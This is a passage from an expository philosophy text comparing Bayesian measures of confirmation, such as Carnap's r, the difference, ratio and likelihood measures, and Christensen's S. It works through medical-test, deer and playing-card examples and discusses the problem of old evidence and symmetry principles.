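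Mortimer's measure, P(E|H) − P(E), is Carnap's r divided by P(H), and Nozick's, P(E|H) − P(E|¬H), is r divided by P(H)P(¬H). When we compare several pieces of evidence for one hypothesis, P(H) is fixed, so all three measures rank the evidence in the same order.

| Positive result | Carnap's r | Mortimer's measure | Nozick's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.178 |
| Broad test | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.711 |

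Mortimer's formula also shows which evidence can benefit from the reversal. Suppose E₁ and E₂ both support H, and E₂ gives H the lower posterior but has the higher r. Since its D is smaller and its r is higher, E₂ must have the higher prior. By Mortimer's formula, P(E₂|H) must exceed P(E₂) by more than P(E₁|H) exceeds P(E₁), so P(E₂|H) must be higher than P(E₁|H). In medical terms, r can reverse the order of two positive results only in favour of the test that detects more of the ill patients. The broad test detects 80 of them and the narrow test detects 18.

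When both the hypothesis and the evidence vary, r and D can disagree completely. Crupi and colleagues compare eight measures and give probabilities for four pairs of hypothesis and evidence under which no two measures rank the pairs the same way. The table shows the results for r and D.

| Pair | P(E) | Prior of H | Posterior of H | D | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
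| 2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.1456 |

The pairs rank 2, 1, 4, 3 by D and 3, 4, 1, 2 by r, the exact reverse. The D values are fairly similar, while P(E) ranges from 0.01 to 0.65, so the ranking by r is the same as the ranking by P(E).

### Surprising predictions

Many people think that a theory gains more from a surprising prediction that comes true than from a safe one. Hájek and Joyce state this precisely as a principle they call *Surprisingness*: if P(H) and P(E|H) stay the same and E supports H, the support falls as P(E) rises. Carnap's measure multiplies the increase in H's probability by P(E), but it still obeys this principle because it equals P(H)[P(E|H) − P(E)].

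So r can rise or fall as P(E) increases, depending on what else stays the same. If the posterior stays the same, P(E) can increase only if the likelihood, P(E|H), increases in the same proportion, as it did when the manufacturer improved the narrow test. If the likelihood stays the same, all the extra probability comes from cases where H is false. Suppose a careless laboratory raises the broad test's false positives from 80 to 440, while the test still detects 80 ill patients. P(E) rises from 0.16 to 0.52, the posterior falls from 0.5 to about 0.15, and r falls from 0.064 to 0.028.

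The clearest case is a prediction that H logically implies. Then P(E|H) = 1, and

r(H,E) = P(H)(1 − P(E))

The table shows four predictions implied by a theory whose prior is 0.1.

| P(E) | Posterior of H | r | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 | infinite |

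All four measures and the posterior rise as the prediction becomes less probable, so r cannot conflict with Final Probability when H logically implies both pieces of evidence. The conflict can arise only with evidence that H makes more probable but does not guarantee, such as a positive result on a test that misses some ill patients.

The measures differ greatly, however, in how much they increase as E becomes less probable. With H fixed, equal drops in P(E) raise r by equal amounts. Reducing P(E) from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.01 to r, and so does reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. But the first reduction raises the posterior only from 0.11 to 0.125, while the second raises it from 0.5 to 1.

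r can never exceed P(H)P(¬H), which is less than P(H). When H implies E, R equals 1/P(E), which has no upper limit across all hypotheses. For a given H, though, R can't exceed 1/P(H), because E must be at least as probable as H. If a theory starts with a probability of one in a million, a successful prediction can give it an R of up to a million, but its r will always be below one millionth. A bold new theory therefore can't have a high r, even if the evidence proves it.

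Hájek and Joyce, citing Hempel's 1966 textbook, note that many philosophers reject Surprisingness because they think the prior probability of data is irrelevant to its confirming power. This is a problem for r, but equally for D, R and L, which all obey the principle.

### Vague reports and irrelevant details

A stronger objection is that r can increase when a report becomes less informative. The graded version of the broad test separates strong positives from weak ones, and r is 0.044 for a strong positive. If the doctor learns only that the result was positive, r rises to 0.064, although the probability of illness is 0.5 instead of 0.83.

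Widening a report to include another outcome that supports H always raises r, by the addition rule for incompatible pieces of evidence. A test's highest possible r therefore comes from reporting only that some outcome favourable to H occurred, counting even those that favour it weakly.

Adding irrelevant detail to the evidence, by contrast, lowers r. Suppose a coin tossed in another building landed heads. "The broad test was positive and the coin landed heads" is half as probable as "the broad test was positive" and gives illness the same posterior, so r falls from 0.064 to 0.032, while D, R and L stay the same. Similarly, a blood reading reported to three decimal places instead of one would typically be about a hundredth as probable. If the extra digits carry no medical information, r also falls to about a hundredth of its value.

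This makes r hard to use as a measure of how strongly a report supports a hypothesis. Real observations come with a lot of irrelevant detail, and we would have to decide how much of it to include before calculating r. The Final Probability principle avoids this problem because irrelevant detail does not affect the posterior.

### The expected change in belief

The best case for r comes from looking at a test before anyone knows the result. We can't expect a test to raise the probability of illness, since the possible posteriors average out to the prior. But we can ask how far the result will move the probability on average, in either direction:

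expected absolute change = P(E) × |P(H|E) − P(H)| + P(¬E) × |P(H|¬E) − P(H)|

The vertical bars mean that we ignore minus signs. The first term is the size of r(H,E), because r is P(E) times the change that E makes. The second is the size of r(H,¬E) for the same reason. These two values of r differ only in sign, so

expected absolute change = 2|r(H,E)|

| Test | Positive results × change | Negative results × change | Average change per patient |
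|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 980 × 0.0163 = 16 | 32/1,000 = 0.032 |
| Broad | 160 × 0.4 = 64 | 840 × 0.0762 = 64 | 128/1,000 = 0.128 |

A positive result on the broad test raises the probability of illness less than a positive result on the narrow test, but it happens much more often. A negative result on the broad test is also more informative, because the broad test misses fewer ill patients. On average, the broad test changes the probability of illness four times as much as the narrow test does.

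Psychologists use this quantity to study how people choose questions. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, calls it *impact* and compares it with other ways of rating a question before hearing the answer. Nelson averages the absolute change in probability over all the hypotheses. When these are just H and ¬H, both probabilities change by the same amount, so the impact of a yes-or-no question is 2|r|. Nelson also shows that, for two hypotheses, impact ranks questions in the same order as the absolute difference between P(E|H) and P(E|¬H), which is the size of Nozick's measure.

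Nelson does not mention Carnap, and neither Carnap nor the commentators discussed so far appear to defend r in this way. The link between r and impact follows from their definitions by simple arithmetic. It suggests a use for r, but it isn't evidence of what Carnap intended.

The reading also explains how r depends on the prior of the hypothesis. Hájek and Joyce describe two clinicians, one almost certain that a patient has strep throat and the other doubtful. Suppose their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and a third clinician's is 0.5. Suppose also that a strep test is positive for 90 per cent of people with strep throat and 10 per cent of people without it.

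| Prior | Posterior if positive | Posterior if negative | r for a positive result | Expected absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.68 | 0.038 | 0.076 |

L is 9 for a positive result in all three cases, because the test is equally accurate in each. But the undecided clinician has much more reason to run it, since the other two will probably get the result they expect, which would change their minds very little.

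Another example from Hájek and Joyce shows why the prior probability of the evidence affects how much depends on a question. A town has 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and H is the hypothesis that Ellen, a randomly chosen resident, is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist proves H, and so does learning that she is a Catholic, so D is 0.008 for both. But r is about 0.0079 for "Baptist" and 0.000016 for "Catholic". This fits the fact that more depends on whether Ellen is a Baptist than on whether she is a Catholic. If she isn't a Baptist, the probability of H falls from 0.992 to 0.2, whereas learning that she isn't a Catholic hardly changes it. Hájek and Joyce see no conflict in saying that two answers provide equal support but that more depends on one question than on the other.

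Nelson reports a real case with a similar contrast. Observers recorded the gender and appearance of about 500 people walking past on a university campus. Of these, 51 per cent were male. Only men had beards, so a beard proved that a person was male. But someone who asked only about beards would guess a person's gender correctly just 59 per cent of the time. Asking about hair length instead raised this to 93 per cent. If we class hair as short or long, these figures imply that r is a little over 0.2 for short hair as evidence that a person is male, and about 0.05 for a beard. Averaging likelihood ratios instead makes the beard question infinitely useful, because one answer is conclusive, however rarely it occurs. Nelson reasonably considers this a defect.

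The odd results about vague reports also become easier to understand. "Was the test positive and did the coin land heads?" is a worse question than "Was the test positive?", because "no" might mean only that the coin landed tails. Its expected change and its r are both half as large.

### Its limits as a rating of tests

Expected change is only one way to rate a test, and it can leave out useful information, such as the grade of a positive result, which a doctor would obviously prefer to know. Ignoring signs, the graded broad test contributes 0.044 for a strong positive, 0.02 for a weak positive and 0.064 for a negative. The total is 0.128, the same as for the ungraded version, because both grades of positive raise the probability of illness, so separating them doesn't affect the average size of the change.

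Two of the alternatives Nelson discusses do reflect the difference. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. *Probability gain* is the expected improvement in the chance of guessing correctly. The table shows both for the clinic.

| Test | Expected absolute change | Information gain | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.032 | 0.053 bits | 0.016 |
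| Broad, ungraded | 0.128 | 0.173 bits | 0 |
| Broad, graded | 0.128 | 0.206 bits | 0.04 |

Without a test, the doctor's best guess is that every patient is healthy, which is right 90 per cent of the time. The narrow test improves on this by 16 patients in 1,000, because 18 of its 20 positives are ill. The ungraded broad test doesn't improve on it, because half of its positives are ill, and guessing "ill" for all of them is right no more often than guessing "healthy". By this standard the narrow test is better, so r ranks the two tests wrongly.

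The right standard depends on what the doctor will do with the result. If missing an illness is far worse than a false alarm, the broad test may be better because it finds 80 of the ill patients instead of 18, even though it doesn't increase the number of correct guesses. Expected change suits someone who wants to learn about H but has no particular decision to make.

Nelson also tested which standard people follow, asking 151 students to rank four questions by how useful they would be for telling apart two equally common kinds of imaginary creature. The most common ranking, given by 32 per cent, matched information gain. Another 27 per cent gave the ranking that matched impact, and nobody gave the one based on likelihood ratios. Because the two kinds of creature were equally common, impact and probability gain agreed exactly, so the experiment can't show which of them the 27 per cent were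 using.

None of this makes P(E) relevant to how strongly a result confirms a hypothesis once the result is known. A 2 per cent chance of winning £800 is worth £16 and a 16 per cent chance of winning £400 is worth £64, so someone choosing between these raffle tickets should normally take the second. But someone who has won £800 has gained more than someone who has won £400, however unlikely the win was. Similarly, a doctor can sensibly choose the broad test for a new patient and still regard a positive result on the narrow test as much stronger evidence of illness than a positive result on the broad one.

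## Evidence that is already known

When a doctor reads a positive result on the broad test, the doctor's probability for that result rises from 0.16 to close to 1, and the probability of illness rises to about 0.5. If the doctor then recalculates D, R and r from these new probabilities, D and r are close to 0 and R is close to 1, which means almost no support, even though the result is the doctor's main reason for suspecting an illness.

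Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. It arises because the standard theory, as Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, takes its probabilities from a particular person's degrees of belief. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that if that person is certain of E, then E can't confirm anything. If P(E) = 1, then P(H and E) = P(H), so P(H|E) = P(H).

The usual example is Mercury's orbit, whose nearest point to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein found that general relativity implied it, and he took the old observations as strong support for his theory.

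Similar reasoning appears in the Carter argument about the origin of life, which *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) criticises. According to the Carter argument, our existence has a likelihood of 1 on every hypothesis because we already know that we exist, so it can't favour any of them. But our existence is clearly evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago, an example the paper takes from Juhl.

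One reply is that nobody should be completely certain of an observation. This preserves the yes-or-no concept of confirmation, because E can still raise the probability of H very slightly when P(E) is 0.999. But the degree of support still shrinks almost to zero.

### Over time and at one time

Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, separates two problems. The first is how someone can become more confident in a theory because of a fact they already knew. The second is how a fact that someone is sure of at a given time can be a good reason for something else they believe at that time.

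Several philosophers, including Daniel Garber, have answered the first question by saying that Einstein did learn something new, that his theory implied Mercury's motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this more plausible by noting that Einstein stressed he had derived the motion without any special extra assumptions. With enough freedom to add assumptions, he could have been sure in advance of getting the right figure, but without them the success was surprising. John Earman objected that this answer replaces Mercury's motion with a fact about logic, when we wanted to know how the motion itself supports the theory.

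Even if the answer works in Einstein's case, it doesn't solve the second problem. Christensen imagines a perfect reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once and has always updated correctly. Such a reasoner never discovers that a theory implies a known fact, but still holds some beliefs firmly and relies on them as reasons for others.

Eells and Earman suggested using the past to solve the second problem too. On their view, E is evidence for H now if learning E once raised the probability of H. In Christensen's counterexample, a man wonders whether deer live in a nearby wood. He finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. Soon afterwards he finds a shed antler, which hardly changes the probability because it is already so high. He now has two equally good reasons to believe that deer live there, but only the droppings ever raised the probability much. If he had found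 the antler first, it would have counted as the stronger evidence on the historical view. But the order in which he found them shouldn't affect how well each supports his belief now.

### How the measures fade

Carnap's measure has a simple ceiling. One of its forms is

r(H,E) = P(E)P(¬E)[P(H|E) − P(H|¬E)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, and P(E) is at most 1, so the size of r can't exceed P(¬E). If someone is 99 per cent sure of E, the size of r is at most 0.01. Dividing r by P(E) gives D, which therefore equals P(¬E) times the bracket, so its size can't exceed P(¬E) either. When E supports H, R lies between 1 and 1/P(E), because P(E|H) can't exceed 1. R therefore approaches its neutral value, 1, as P(E) approaches 1.

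L is less simple. For a given prior of H, it is highest when H guarantees E, and then

L = P(¬H) / [P(¬H) − P(¬E)]

provided that ¬H is more probable than ¬E. Christensen calculates that if P(E) is 0.99 and P(H) is 0.75, L can't exceed about 1.04. L can stay high only if H is itself about as certain as E, since there is no ceiling once ¬H is no more probable than ¬E.

The strep test from the previous section illustrates all this. For the undecided clinician, a positive result would raise the probability of strep throat to 0.9 and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. Suppose a positive result appears as a slowly darkening line on a strip. As the clinician becomes surer that the line is there, P(E) rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence, P(H|E) stays at 0.9 and P(H|¬E) at 0.1. The table includes Z, the rise in H's probability as a share of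 the greatest possible rise, and Christensen's measure, S = P(H|E) − P(H|¬E).

| P(E) | P(H) | D | r | R | L | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.072 | 1.10 | 1.98 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.0079 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Mortimer's measure falls from 0.4 to about 0.009 and Nozick's from 0.8 to about 0.08. Only S stays the same. The clinician has gone from even odds to near-confidence entirely because of the line, yet the support it provides keeps falling on every other measure.

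L falls in the last row even though the strip is as accurate as before, because L is calculated there from the clinician's current beliefs, not from the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 that describe the strip's accuracy. The clinician now considers a positive result very probable whether or not the patient has strep throat, so P(E|H) is about 0.999 and P(E|¬H) is about 0.917.

### Dividing out the prior of the evidence

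The bracket in the form of r above is S, so

S(H,E) = r(H,E) / [P(E)P(¬E)]

Christensen's measure S is Carnap's r divided by P(E)P(¬E), the factor that makes r approach zero as P(E) approaches 1. Since r = P(E)D, S also equals D / P(¬E).

Christensen reaches the second formula directly. D measures how far P(H) would rise if P(E) rose to 1. That depends on how closely E and H are connected and on how far P(E) is below 1, but only the connection matters for support. He therefore divides D by 1 − P(E). If P(E) is 0.75, this multiplies D by 4. If P(E) is 0.99, it multiplies D by 100, which brings the clinician's 0.008 back to 0.8.

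Another way to see it is to rewrite the probability of H as

P(H) = P(H|¬E) + P(E) × S

As long as P(H|E) and P(H|¬E) stay fixed, P(H) rises linearly with P(E), and S is the slope. D is how much further P(H) would rise if P(E) reached 1.

Christensen calls the support that E has already given H *actualized support*. It is P(H) − P(H|¬E), the amount by which H is more probable than it would be without E. Adding the potential support that remains, P(H|E) − P(H), gives S. Actualized and potential support are both 0.4 in the first row of the table, and are 0.792 and 0.008 respectively in the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* expresses the same sum as D for E minus D for ¬E.

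S also helps with the less famous problem of *probable hypotheses*, as Christensen calls it. Once H is close to certain, no evidence can raise its probability much, so D assigns almost no support to the beliefs we are surest of. S can still be large, because it includes the support that made H probable.

James Joyce defended S in the same year for a different reason. He thinks D and S measure different things, which he and Alan Hájek later called *incremental* and *probative* evidence. Incremental evidence is how much learning E would change the total evidence for H. Probative evidence is how much the total evidence for H depends on whether E is true. Hájek and Joyce write that the problem of old evidence then "evaporates", because Mercury's motion had little incremental value for someone who already knew it, but great probative value. Joyce applies S even when P(E) is 1, where Christensen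 leaves it undefined. He uses a theory of conditional probability in which someone can be certain of E and still have an opinion about how probable H would be if E were false.

### When several facts are known

S works well as long as only one piece of evidence becomes nearly certain. Earman had already considered and rejected it because, when H implies several known facts, they all support H equally according to S. If H implies E, then H is impossible without E, so P(H|¬E) = 0 and S equals P(H|E). If P(E) is also 1, then P(H|E) equals P(H), so S has the same value for every such E.

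Christensen tests the objection on a die roll. The hypothesis is "six", and the two pieces of evidence are "even" and "a multiple of three". At first S is 1/3 for "even" and 1/2 for "a multiple of three", which seems right, because the second leaves fewer possibilities open. Then a reliable witness reports that the number is even, raising the probability of "even" to 0.99. S for "even" stays at 1/3, but S for "a multiple of three" rises to 0.99, because an even multiple of three has to be a six. If a second witness then reports a multiple of three, both values end up close to 1 and almost equal.

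The deer example has the opposite problem. Suppose the man starts with a probability of 0.5 that deer live in the wood, 0.001 that there are droppings at one particular spot and 0.0001 that there is an antler at another. S is then about 0.5 for each. After he finds the droppings, S for the antler drops almost to zero, because deer are now very probable with or without it. When he finds the antler as well, S for the droppings also drops almost to zero. One of his two reasons counted as support on the historical view, but neither now does by S, although S is high for the statement that at least one of them is true.

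The same happens if the undecided clinician runs several strep tests with independent errors and all are positive. If we treat the other results as certain, S for any one result is 0.8 with one test, 0.49 with two, 0.1 with three and 0.012 with four. This is reasonable as a measure of dependence, since with four positive results the diagnosis would still be well supported without one of them. It is much less reasonable as a measure of support, because the fourth test is as good as the first. Scientific theories usually rest on many known facts, so this problem severely limits S.

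Christensen traces these failures to the lack of a distinction in S between background knowledge and other specific evidence. We judge the antler against our background knowledge of deer and set aside other specific evidence, such as the droppings, but S treats everything except E as background. He concludes that any measure calculated only from a person's current degrees of belief will have this fault. He recommends S as a tool for understanding confirmation, not as a correct account of it, though critics of S sometimes attack a stronger claim.

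### The objection from Final Probability

Eells and Fitelson objected to S in 2000 because it violates the Final Probability principle. Since S = D / P(¬E), two pieces of evidence that give the same hypothesis the same posterior have the same D, but S is higher for the more probable one. In the clinic, S is about 0.82 for a positive result on the narrow test and 0.87 for one on its improved version.

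This is consistent with the constant 0.8 in the table of measures, where P(H|E) and P(H|¬E) were fixed and the prior of H varied. In the clinic, the prior and posterior of H are fixed, so a higher P(E) requires a lower P(H|¬E).

In *A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation*, Climenhaga (2012) notes that Eells and Fitelson's only argument for the principle was that popular solutions to other puzzles rely on it. A defender of S could answer that those solutions must be wrong, so Climenhaga gives an example. A detective suspects that a murderer fled through a forest and finds the weapon there, in sector 12 of 100 equal sectors. The prior probability that the murderer fled that way is 0.5. The weapon had a 0.7 chance of being in the forest if the murderer fled that way and a 0.001 chance if not, and was equally likely to be in any of the sectors. The detective can report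 either that the weapon is in the forest or that it is in sector 12.

| Report | P(E) | Posterior | D | L | S | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the forest | 0.3505 | 0.9986 | 0.4986 | 700 | 0.768 | 0.175 |
| In sector 12 | 0.0035 | 0.9986 | 0.4986 | 700 | 0.500 | 0.0017 |

The sector makes no difference to whether the murderer came through the forest, yet S is about a third lower for the more exact report. Climenhaga notes that Carnap's measure, r, has the same fault. The fault is far worse for r, which drops to a hundredth. Further detail would keep shrinking r towards zero, but S can't fall below D when the evidence supports H.

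A pluralist like Joyce can reply that S is right about something, since the detective's belief does depend more on the weapon's being in the forest than on its being in sector 12. Climenhaga answers that learning the sector also rules out the possibility that the weapon isn't in the forest, so it removes every doubt that the vaguer report removes. Comparing E only with its own negation is therefore arbitrary. This seems decisive against S as a measure of how strongly a report supports a hypothesis. Dependence may still be an important quantity, but we shouldn't call it degree of confirmation. Joyce concedes something close to this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes’ Theorem*, where he says that neither S nor Carnap's measure captures incremental evidence.

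Changing the formula can't remove the conflict. Given Final Probability and the usual assumption that only the probabilities of H, of E and of both matter, support depends only on the prior and posterior of H. In the strep example, these are 0.5 and 0.9 in the first row and 0.892 and 0.9 in the last. A measure that stayed constant down the table would have to give the same value to any rise from 0.892 to 0.9 as to any rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which nobody who wants to measure an increase in firmness could accept. So anyone who keeps Final Probability has to solve the problem of old evidence by changing the probabilities rather than the measure.

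### What if we hadn't known?

An obvious change is to use the probabilities the person would have had without knowing E. The clinician would have given strep throat a probability of 0.5 before seeing the strip, so D is 0.4, L is 9 and r is 0.2. These values stay the same however dark the line on the strip has become since.

Colin Howson was the main defender of this approach. It works when the evidence was learned recently and the earlier beliefs are clear, as with the strip, but it is hard to say what Einstein would have believed about gravity if nobody had noticed anything odd about Mercury. Christensen adds that the imagined situation may bring in irrelevant changes. Perhaps the clinician would have missed the line only after several drinks, and after several drinks believes that everyone has strep throat. The beliefs the clinician would have had without seeing the line would then be a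 useless guide to what the line supports.

*The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) raises similar doubts about whether we can work out the imagined background and the degrees of belief that go with it. Howson himself eventually concluded that the subjective theory "cannot solve the deceptively simple but actually intractable old evidence problem", as quoted in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017).

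The vagueness affects some measures more than others. Two reconstructions of the clinician's earlier beliefs could agree on the prior and posterior of H but disagree about P(E). D, R and L would then be the same on both reconstructions, but r would differ. L needs the least reconstruction when the hypotheses fix the likelihoods. For example, the strip's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone has looked at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Hawthorne and Climenhaga have argued for using objective likelihoods of this kind.

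*Fragmentation and Old Evidence* draws on the idea that a person's beliefs are not a single unified system, which would allow someone to be sure of E in one part of their thinking and leave it open in another. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) denies that there was ever a real problem and attributes the apparent one to a misunderstanding of how Bayesian analysis works. It holds that Mercury's motion has considerable value as evidence for general relativity, but warns that people who build a theory partly from known data may overestimate how probable the theory makes those data. This sensible warning applies to every measure that uses P(E|H).

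### Carnap's initial probabilities

Carnap's own P did not stand for anyone's current beliefs, so r keeps its value when someone learns E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Brössel argued in 2012 that this offers a way out of the problem of old evidence, because the initial probability of E is normally far from 1 even when a scientist already knows E. So r shrinks in the strep example only because the calculation used the clinician's beliefs, which Carnap's definition doesn't require.

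Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, gives a related reason for keeping known evidence out of P. Giving E a probability of 1 hides how much H depends on E, though it avoids having to write E as a premise. In deductive logic, people don't drop a premise from an argument just because they are sure it is true.

Christensen doubts that a purely initial function would be enough. Droppings are evidence of deer only because we know a good deal about deer, and we learned that from experience too. A function that included no experience would not connect droppings with deer. But if the function includes everything we know except the antler, it also includes the droppings, and the antler again gives almost no support to the hypothesis that there are deer.

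Carnap's general formula includes background knowledge K, so we can draw the missing distinction by putting the biology of deer into K and leaving out both the droppings and the antler. The formula doesn't determine what belongs in K, so we have to judge which facts are in question. People make such judgements all the time, and Maher's account of confirmation explicitly allows them to depend on context. Choosing K this way seems the most promising solution, and it can be used with every measure.

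The measures still disagree when K contains only the biology. The droppings and the antler each raise the probability of deer from 0.5 to nearly 1, so D is about 0.5 for both, as Christensen's intuition requires. But Carnap's measure, calculated given K, is about 0.0005 for the droppings and 0.00005 for the antler. The antler's value is a tenth as large because an antler at that exact spot was ten times less likely than droppings.

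## Symmetry and conclusive evidence

Carnap's measure r has the same value when the evidence and the hypothesis are swapped. An antler at one spot in a wood practically proves that deer live in the wood, but the fact that deer live there hardly makes it likely that an antler is lying at that particular spot. Similarly, in deductive logic, one statement can imply another without the reverse being true. Carnap saw inductive logic as an extension of deductive logic, as Crupi and colleagues note, so we might expect a measure of confirmation to distinguish the two directions.

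These symmetries follow from the formula r = ad − bc. Swapping H and E exchanges *b* and *c*, the probabilities that only one of the two is true, so neither product changes. Negating only one statement gives bc − ad, which reverses the sign of r, and negating both restores the original value.

### Jacks and face cards

Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, in which 12 of the 52 cards are face cards (jacks, queens and kings). Learning that the card is a jack makes it certain that it is a face card, but learning that it is a face card raises the probability that it is a jack only from 1/13 to 1/3. Yet r is the same in both directions, 1/13 − (1/13 × 3/13) = 10/169, whereas D is 10/13 for "face card" given "jack" and 10/39 for "jack" given "face card".

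| Evidence | Hypothesis | r | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Face card | 0.059 | 0.77 | infinite |
| Face card | Jack | 0.059 | 0.26 | 6 |
| Not a jack | Face card | −0.059 | −0.064 | 0.67 |
| Jack | Not a face card | −0.059 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Not a jack | Not a face card | 0.059 | 0.064 | 1.5 |

Eells and Fitelson used cases like this to judge the four symmetries that Carnap had proved for r. They reject three of them.

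| Change | What the symmetry requires | Verdict | Measures that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap H and E | The same value | Reject | r, R |
| Negate E | The same size, opposite sign | Reject | r, S |
| Negate H | The same size, opposite sign | Accept | r, D, L, S |
| Negate both | The same value | Reject | r, S |

In their main example, drawing the seven of spades proves that the card is black, whereas learning only that the card is not the seven of spades lowers the probability of black from 1/2 to 25/51. The difference measure D is 1/2 in the first case and −1/102 in the second, while Carnap's r is 1/104 and −1/104. In their scientific example, a single white raven would refute the hypothesis that all ravens are black, but if we are already almost certain of the hypothesis, finding one more object that isn't a non-black raven would hardly support it.

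Logical proof isn't essential to these examples. Eells and Fitelson point out that the differences remain if a very reliable but fallible assistant reports the card or the bird.

They accept the symmetry for negating H because the probabilities of H and ¬H have a fixed total, so whatever one gains the other loses. They admit that this argument isn't definitive, but say they could think of no counterexample. The argument also seems to assume that we should measure the gain by subtraction. If the probability of H rises from 0.01 to 0.02, R is 2 for H and about 0.99 for ¬H, and a defender of R may see nothing wrong with that.

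Of the five measures in the table, only D and L give the correct verdict in every case. This counts against r as a measure of support, but not as a measure of how much depends on a question, because "jack" and "not a jack" answer the same question.

### Swapping and refutation

Eells and Fitelson's counterexamples to swapping H and E all involve evidence that supports the hypothesis. Crupi and colleagues noticed this and thought that swapping might be harmless when the evidence counts against the hypothesis. No card is both an ace and a face card, so it seems to them that "ace" counts against "face card" exactly as strongly as the reverse. Carnap's measure fits this judgment, since it is −3/169 in both directions, but D is −3/13 when "ace" is the evidence and −1/13 when "face card" is.

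They base this on the principle that a symmetry should hold for supporting evidence exactly when it holds for logical implication, and for counter-evidence exactly when it holds for refutation. Refutation is mutual, so swapping evidence and hypothesis should not change the strength of counter-evidence. Implication is not mutual, but it does contrapose. Since every jack is a face card, a card that isn't a face card can't be a jack. So "jack" should support "face card" exactly as strongly as "not a face card" supports "not a jack".

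There are seven ways to swap the two statements, negate one or both of them, or do some of each. Crupi and colleagues work out what their principle requires for all seven and prove that the whole list follows from two requirements. Negating H must always reverse the sign, and swapping H and E must preserve the value for counter-evidence but not for support. Contraposition, for example, takes three steps. If E supports H and c is the measure, then

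c(H,E) = −c(¬H,E) = −c(E,¬H) = c(¬E,¬H)

The outer steps negate the hypothesis. The middle one swaps the two statements, which is allowed because E counts against ¬H.

A defender of D can dispute the principle's starting point. "Ace" refutes a hypothesis whose probability was 3/13, while "face card" refutes one whose probability was only 1/13. Both refutations are complete, but the first changes our opinions more, so equal values are appropriate only if the measure is meant to show how close evidence comes to refuting a hypothesis.

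Koscholke proposes a much weaker requirement in *A weak symmetry condition for probabilistic measures of confirmation* (2018). For every value a measure can take, swapping H and E should preserve that value in at least one case. Carnap's r satisfies this requirement automatically, but D and Mortimer's measure do not.

We can see why D fails by asking when it is the same in both directions. Since D is r divided by the prior of the evidence, this happens only when H and E have the same prior or D is 0. When the priors are equal, D can be close to 1, as it is for two very improbable statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances, but it can never be below −1/2. If both priors are *p* and *p* is at most 1/2, the probability can't fall by more than *p*. If *p* is greater than 1/2, H and E have to overlap, which limits the fall even more. So evidence that lowers a probability from 0.9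 to 0.1 has a D of −0.8, a value D can never have in both directions. This difference between support and counter-evidence is odd, but perhaps it shouldn't worry someone who wants to know only how far a probability has moved.

### When rarer proof counts for less

When E implies H, r reduces to P(E)P(¬H), so if two pieces of evidence both prove the same hypothesis, the less probable one has the lower r. For a card drawn at random from a standard deck, "black", "spade" and "seven of spades" all prove that the card is black, but their r values are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/104.

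Inconclusive evidence can have a higher r than conclusive evidence. Learning that the card isn't a diamond raises the probability that it's black from 1/2 only to 2/3, and r is 1/2 − (1/2 × 3/4) = 1/8. That equals the value for "spade" and is 13 times the value for "seven of spades", although each of those proves that the card is black.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D and L avoid this problem for any single hypothesis because they rank all evidence that proves H equally and above any evidence that doesn't, as the Final Probability principle requires. Crupi and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that any proof of any hypothesis rank above any evidence that falls short of proof, and any refutation rank below any evidence that falls short of refutation. They use a fair die to prove that most measures fail this requirement. Learning that the throw is a two proves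 that it isn't a one. Learning only that it is a one or a two leaves "one" with a probability of 1/2.

| Evidence | Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | r | D | R | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Not one | 5/6 | 1 | 1/36 | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1/5 | infinite |
| One or two | One | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 5 |

Only L ranks the proof first. Carnap's measure scores the inconclusive evidence four times as high as the proof, and D scores it twice as high.

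There is a good reason for D's result. "Not one" was already very probable, so proving it could add only 1/6 to its probability, and D is supposed to measure how much the evidence adds. This reason doesn't apply to Carnap's r in the black card example, where the hypothesis and its prior stay the same and only the evidence changes.

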